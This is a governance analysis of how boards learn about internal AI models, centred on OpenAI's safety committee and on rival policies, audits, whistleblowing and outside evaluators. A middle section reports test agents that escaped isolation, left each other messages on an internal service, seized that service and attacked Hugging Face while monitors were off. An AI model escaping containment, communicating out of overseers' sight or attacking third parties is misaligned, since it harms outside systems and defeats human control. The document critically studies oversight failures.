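OpenAI's thinking about internal models has changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted OpenAI as writing in August that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, OpenAI says it tests a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors the model closely.

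### Two formal delays

In O'Brien's interview, published in November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, he testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He said that nobody had pushed back. The quotation comes from the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain cites. Although critical of OpenAI, Not For Private Gain accepts the testimony as evidence that the company is complying with that part of the agreements.

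Kolter was describing his own committee's work, so he had some interest in making it sound effective. He did not identify the models, and OpenAI has not explained what worried the committee or what changed during the delays. The committee may have made only two formal requests because it is timid, or because the company usually does the work before anyone has to ask. Outsiders can't tell which without a list of the models the committee reviewed.

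The informal delays may be the more revealing part of his testimony. They suggest that OpenAI cannot easily release a model until the committee has finished its review, so an unanswered question can delay the release, which gives executives a strong reason to answer. The outside directors of 2022 had no such leverage over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released without their knowledge.

The committee loses this advantage with an internal model. Unless it has the right to stop them, staff can keep using a research model while a question from the SSC goes unanswered. Executives therefore have less reason to answer promptly or to volunteer information that directors didn't ask for. For the same reason, Kolter's testimony is good evidence of what the committee can see before a release, but little evidence of what it can see of models used only inside OpenAI.

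### Why does Paul Christiano's appointment matter?

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said he would also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and done early work on training models with human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

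A director with his background can ask questions that most directors wouldn't think of, such as whether engineers trained a model against the monitors that now supervise it, and he would notice an evasive answer. Kolter is also an expert in machine learning, so the SSC now has at least two members who can discuss a model with the people who built it. None of the outside directors in November 2023 had built a career in AI research.

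Christiano (2026) explained his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

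He also works for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The Foundation said that he would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Without the recusal from model evaluations, he could have learned about a rival's unreleased model through his government job while helping to oversee OpenAI's. The recusal applies to his government job, so it does not limit what he can see or decide at OpenAI.

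OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met that promise about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year. The *Report Card* suggests that the timing had more to do with publicity than governance, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face attack. That may be so, but a company interested only in publicity could have found a director less likely to embarrass it.

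### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own, in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got out and, apparently looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

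In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype might therefore never have come before the SSC for the final review that the term "pre-release" suggests.

OpenAI published a full account on 26 August. The dates below come mainly from its technical report and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

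| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that were supposed to work separately begin leaving one another messages | Nobody |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which also saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test whose agents are using the message board | On-call responders, who advised that there was no need to stop the test |
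| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained control of an internal service | Incident responders; their leaders did not grasp that the agents were communicating |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | The staff running them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not yet who was responsible |
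| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI does not know that its own models did it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public; by now the SSC is receiving briefings |

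The information stopped well below the board of directors. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling a more serious problem with the same service did not know the message board existed, so they could hardly have told the directors about it.

This failure differs from the ones the 2023 board complained about. Toner and McCauley believed that Altman knew things and did not pass them on. In the summer of 2026, even a candid chief executive might have had nothing to report about the message board, because the staff who had seen it had not told the right people. A rule requiring executives to tell the directors everything important would not have helped.

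OpenAI has admitted most of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a line that Fortune (2026) also highlighted. In the summary it published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more harshly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to The Decoder's summary of Reuters' timeline, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble in July and when OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. The delay was much longer if it is measured from what the internal team saw in May.

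The model in the attack also didn't quite fit either of the usual categories, released or internally deployed. OpenAI was still training and testing it, and nobody was using it for real work. Before the attack, the company used automated monitors to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its major training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

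A board that asked only about models in internal deployment could therefore have received a true and reassuring answer in June 2026. The SSC's remit also covers development, but a member would have had to ask about tests as well as use.

### Did anyone tell the committee beforehand?

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no new security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces part of the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

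The reporters had seen the messages, so there is little reason to doubt the warnings existed. The employees had identified the weakness that OpenAI later admitted, a lack of monitoring during tests, though they may not have foreseen agents attacking another company. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, concluded that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. That goes too far on the public evidence, because a board's responsibility depends heavily on what it knew.

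Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about the emails, the agents' behavior in May or the problem in July. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review of the attack and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. The review and the briefings both came after the discovery. Not For Private Gain looked for evidence of whether the committee had learned of earlier failures to contain the models and found none either way.

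The committee very probably did not hear about the message board in May or June, unless an employee went to a director privately, as someone had once gone to McCauley. It might have heard about the July outage, since OpenAI had opened a formal security incident, but the public announcement came only two weeks later. The most troubling possibility is that the committee never saw the employees' emails. Executives had them and could easily have passed them on, and the subject was within the SSC's remit. If the executives did not pass them on, OpenAI has repeated something close to the 2023 problem, despite having a committee meant to prevent it.

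If the directors did receive the warnings, they had a chance to ask for better monitoring before the attack, and their own conduct would look quite different. Whether they received them is therefore an awkward question for the committee as well as for management, which may be one reason neither has answered it.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes address the late June failure fairly directly. But the published outline of the new procedure concerns staff and does not require anyone to inform the SSC. The technical report mentions the committee separately, as a source of "independent Board-level oversight".

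California's attorney general, who had negotiated one of the restructuring agreements, sued both OpenAI and the Foundation in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying little beyond public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

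No court has ruled on these allegations, and the figure of 80 could include trivial cases as well as serious ones. Still, an obvious question for the SSC's members to ask is how many of those cases they heard about at the time. The complaint also shows the limits of relying on an attorney general to protect a charity. Bonta's office had a written agreement, a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and the power to issue subpoenas, but says it still could not get a full list.

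### What do the critics say is missing?

The Not For Private Gain report called the restructuring a major loss for the public, and Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote it, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during the Musk case. Even so, Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice, and that he was "cautiously optimistic" provided the committee could hire staff.

By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help oversee the company. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and without their own staff they must rely on the company's employees to explain its models. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the critics rate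 the company "potentially noncompliant" with this commitment.

They may be wrong about the facts, since OpenAI could have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. Company employees also have a great advantage over independent staff because they know the models. But an employee who prepares a paper for the SSC still answers to an executive who may not like its findings. A few people who worked only for the committee could at least check whether the papers left anything out.

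When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit employed its own safety researchers, he said it was a "grantmaking organization", while the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't regard oversight as part of the nonprofit's job. That seems a little unfair to Taylor, who was answering a question about research. It makes sense for the company to do most of the safety work, because it has the models and the engineers. But somebody outside management has to check that work, and the agreements make this the Foundation's responsibility.

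The second criticism concerns the boards. Before Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Now nine of eleven sit on both. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026 and run companies that are OpenAI customers. By the critics' count, six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

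This overlap may help keep directors informed, because nine of the Foundation's directors learn whatever the company's board learns without anyone having to pass it along. But it also makes their decisions harder, since the same people who plan the company's growth must decide, as the Foundation's directors, whether to slow it down. Altman is one of the nine, so the Foundation's board would have to either include him in a discussion of his own candor or ask him to leave.

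The third criticism is that too many of the terms are secret. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority, the contract that gives it a right of approval, or the agreement for the company to supply the Foundation with staff and services. The critics therefore had to mark several commitments on their list as "presumed compliant", including the committee's status and the chair's right to observe meetings. OpenAI has a reason to keep the committee's discussions about a model confidential, because a leak could help a rival, but it is much harder to see how a rival could use the rules on what the committee may discuss.

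OpenAI has answered these criticisms only in part. It can point to Christiano's appointment, the delays that Kolter described, a costly pause in training, an outside investigation of the attack, and a long published account of its own mistakes, which few companies would produce. These count in its favor, but they don't show how much the SSC ordinarily knows about internal models. Even some insiders have had to seek the committee's attention in public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee after OpenAI dismissed them in the fall of 2026.

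### Has the first annual report appeared?

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Public benefit corporations normally have to report on their public purpose, and the Fletcher School at Tufts University describes an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public as a feature of this type of company. If the year runs from the restructuring's closing in late October 2025, the first report was due around the end of October 2026.

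OpenAI had not published the report when Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September, and it seems not to have appeared by early December. It may be late. A company could also argue that a report on the first year should come out some time after the year ends, as annual accounts do.

The critics had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed a model or demanded safeguards, what part the committee played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and how the company informed it of earlier incidents. They also wanted figures for the committee's budget, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, so that readers could compare one year with the next. But the agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could probably comply by writing at length about medical grants and disclosing nothing about the committee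 except that it exists.

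## What would give a board a reliable view of internal models?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information about a model, but its members first have to hear that the model exists. In 2023 the outside directors relied on executives, or on an employee who happened to speak to one of them, to learn about new models. A board could instead set rules for what management must report, hire its own staff, give employees a safe way to reach directors, or have outside evaluators report to it.

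### Fixed triggers

A board can decide in advance which events it must hear about and how soon, so that management has no decision to make when one occurs. A board worried about internal models might, for example, require a notice within a week whenever:

- a newly trained model beats the company's best earlier model on an agreed set of tests;
- more than 50 employees can use a model, or it can act on company systems without a person approving each step;
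- anyone outside the company, including a business partner, can use a model;
- a model reaches a system that it has no permission to use.

The rule about outsiders would have covered ChatGPT's launch. Under it, the directors would also have learned in the summer of 2022 that customers were already using GPT-4. They might not have learned of Microsoft's test in India, because OpenAI's leaders may not have known about it themselves. To learn of such tests, OpenAI would have needed a contract requiring Microsoft to report them. All four rules could have missed Q*, because researchers were excited about what it might become while it was still solving grade-school math.

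OpenAI's rival Anthropic has published rules of this kind in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The report must cover every public model and any internal model that does large-scale research on its own. It must cover other internal models only if Anthropic has decided that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either of acting against their developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting or of automating research.

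These rules leave a gap. A report's cutoff date can fall 30 days before publication, so a model that staff began using just after one cutoff might not appear in a report for about seven months. If Anthropic decides that an internal model is much riskier than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, regardless of when staff started using the model.

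Capability thresholds are also hard to apply. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It reworded its definition of automated research in April and July. In the policy's first year, it had also run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting the model reason in writing. Anthropic thought this had made little difference, but a model tested that way can look weaker than it is and stay below a threshold.

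Simple facts make better triggers for notifying the board than judgments about capability or risk. A company's computers can record how many people have access to a model and whether it has reached the internet, and a notice based on those records can go out even if nobody has realized how serious the event is. OpenAI's staff did not realize how serious it was when agents got onto the internet without permission in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

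### What do Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise?

Anthropic's policy gives duties to both its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects most of the directors.

| Matter | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Receives each one after management approves it | The same |
| A report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway | Must approve it | Must approve it |
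| Training, tests and safeguards between reports | No promise of regular briefings | Regular briefings |
| Staff reports that the company has broken the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a confirmed and serious safety risk | No specific promise |
| Outside reviewers of Risk Reports | Management consults it on the choice | Must approve the choice, and can demand a review |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve them | The board consults it |

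For most Risk Reports, the chief executive and the official who runs the policy decide whether to go ahead, and tell the directors and trustees afterwards. The directors can still object, but by then staff may be using the model. The directors have a say beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends largely on what competitors are doing.

Google DeepMind has promised much less in public. Its safety framework mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published rules of 12 developers, could not tell whether these bodies oversee management or just advise it. There is also little public evidence of what the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hear about unreleased models.

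The same study gave OpenAI 90 percent for oversight by a board-level risk committee and Anthropic 25 percent. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less. These scores measure written rules, not what directors learn. OpenAI did well because its framework lets the SSC "require reports and information" from management and lets the board reverse management's decisions. Anthropic lost points because it had no designated risk committee, although its board received reports on its models without having to ask. Automatic reports are more useful than a right to request them when directors have never heard of an internal model.

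It is harder to tell how well Anthropic's rules work in practice. The company reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Neither the policy nor the log records an occasion when the board or the trust rejected a report. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, which at least gives the trustees a public voice.

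### Staff who answer to the board

Large companies typically use an internal audit team to check what executives tell directors. The team reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a common model of risk management in which this team is the third of three groups. The people who build and sell the products are responsible for the risks of those products. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support them and challenge their decisions. The internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

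An executive in charge of risk might tell the board that a new model is safe, and the head of audit would tell it whether the tests justified that claim. To find out, auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Schuett points out that the people who test a model are often those who built it, so they may unintentionally play down worrying results.

In 2022 an auditor could have compared the Deployment Safety Board's approvals with what Altman told the directors about GPT-4's three features. By checking whether OpenAI followed its review process, the auditor might also have found that Microsoft's test in India had gone ahead without a review. An audit would probably have made little difference to what the board knew about ChatGPT's launch, because no known rule required management to tell the board about a launch. Schuett writes that it is hard to tell what an audit team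 would have changed in the dispute between Altman and his board.

Schuett cites studies of other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for good auditors. There is hardly any evidence yet for AI companies, since Schuett found no sign that any leading developer had an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) also found that outside checks of these companies mostly concerned particular models or security certificates, and rarely covered internal use.

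Audits can examine the models, the systems around them, or the company's decision-making. Audits of the surrounding systems look especially useful for internal models. An auditor would check, for instance, whether monitoring software runs wherever staff use a model. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have found that gap without understanding how the model worked.

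Annual audits could come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could be released between audits. They discuss more frequent audits and continuous automated checks, which cost more and take up researchers' time. To address the secrecy problem, they propose a permanent head of audit inside the company, with outside specialists who see sensitive material only when they need it. A European code of practice that many developers have signed requires the results of such risk assessments to reach the board, but it doesn't specify who should carry them out.

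Audits can still fail. Executives may informally influence auditors, especially if they control the auditors' budgets or careers, and few people know both auditing and AI. Audits can also delay releases. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A small group of technical advisers hired by the board would be simpler to set up. They would help part-time directors understand test results and think of questions, while auditors check whether the company follows its procedures. Ten advisers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $200 billion stake in the business. Much of that stake is not cash, but cost is clearly not the obstacle. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own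 lawyer. Such a lawyer could tell directors what they are entitled to see without having to consult management first.

### A protected line from employees to directors

Much of what the 2023 board learned came from inside the company. An employee told McCauley about the test in India, and Murati supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. But the directors heard about India by luck. A formal channel would give any employee a named director to contact, allow anonymous reports, and forbid managers from punishing anyone who reports.

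Anthropic promises much of this. Staff can report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the official who runs the policy. If the complaint is about that official, at least one director must receive it. The quarterly updates to the board include even reports that the company cannot confirm, so management can't keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it. However, AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the channel covers only breaches of that policy and leaves other misconduct to separate rules. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous, but can't point to a broken commitment, may not know whether the channel covers their concern.

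Written protection also does little good if employees expect to lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which gave many of its safety staff reason to wonder about their own jobs. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal investigation had found them going "outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly gave confidential material to an outside AI safety organization.

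The three replied a week later in an open letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and denied leaking information to the press about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Each gave a different account of the dismissal.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

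Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He also wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

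OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, but didn't say what they had shared or with whom. Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and good intentions would not show that the researchers had followed the rules. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was making up its policies for the METR investigation as it went along, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the policies were clear.

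Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. If that is right, he lost his job even though he had direct contact with directors. The directors may have liked the project without knowing exactly what he was sending to other companies. The letter also mentions a rumor that the three had shared a memo meant for the board, an accusation they said OpenAI never put to them.

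California law protects internal reports but generally not disclosures to private outsiders, Charlie Bullock explained. Nolan reported that Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected, and that he reserved judgment on the dismissals. An employee with a concern about an internal model is therefore safer telling a director than telling METR, unless the company has authorized the contact with METR. Companies should make this difference clear to staff, because an employee who doesn't know which reports are protected may tell nobody.

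Fear could make a board much less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose 200 employees know about one, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it to a director, independently of the others. The chance that the board hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If seeing colleagues dismissed cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.2 percent, the board's chance of hearing falls to 33 percent. If only ten employees know, the same change cuts the board's chance from about 10 percent to 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an employee line works better for a widely used model than for a secret one.

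### Outside evaluators who report to directors

Outside evaluators can test a model without their careers depending on the company. OpenAI used outside testers in 2022, but they reported to the company's staff. If their contracts had required them to send their findings to the board as well, Nathan Labenz would not have had to seek out a director, and she could have compared his results with the other testers'.

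Anthropic's policy comes fairly close to this. When it commissions a full outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, receive the report with almost nothing removed within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI governance, calls the capability requirement a very high bar. The trust's power to demand a review, added in April 2026, does not depend on that requirement, so it matters more for now.

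METR has questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those questions were public, so Anthropic's directors could read them even if management did not pass them on.

OpenAI's arrangements have been more improvised. After the Hugging Face attack, it let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, into the company for six days, and Nolan reported criticism that this was too little time and access. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access or end its work with METR. Anthropic also said in September that it would let outside evaluators check its safety practices.

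At both companies, management can still largely decide what evaluators see. It can give them the wrong version of a model or too little time, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. Evaluators also rely on employees to explain what they are looking at, and Korbak's case may discourage employees from volunteering to do so. A board could reduce these problems by hiring the evaluators itself, setting the scope of their work, and requiring management to get the board's consent before refusing them access.

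### Would executives share less?

Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that a chief executive will tell a stricter board less, because the board could use what he says to overrule him. This is a problem only for information the board can't get without him.

Automatic notices from access records rely least on management to decide what the board learns. No executive has to choose to send them, although someone could keep a model off the usual systems. Auditors with their own access to records and staff are also largely independent of management, as long as the board controls their pay and appointment. Employees can choose to report what they know, but executives can influence that choice by how they treat people who speak up. Reports that begin with management's judgment of a model's risk rely on management entirely, as do evaluators who see only what management shows them.

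These channels can also give an executive a reason to be open. In the earlier example, he revealed a model only if the board had more than a 25 percent chance of finding out anyway. For a model known to a small team, that chance was 10 percent. If the board hires auditors who have an independent 15 percent chance of discovering the model, the total rises to 23.5 percent, and he still keeps quiet. If employees also have an independent 15 percent chance of reporting it, the total reaches about 35 percent, and he does better to tell the board himself.

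He might instead respond by letting fewer people work on the model or by writing less down. That would make the research slower and probably less safe, so a board should watch for teams that suddenly become smaller or more secretive. The board would also still need to talk to executives, because access records can show that 900 employees use a model, but not that the chief scientist expects its successor to be far more capable. Expectations of that kind made Q* important in 2023.
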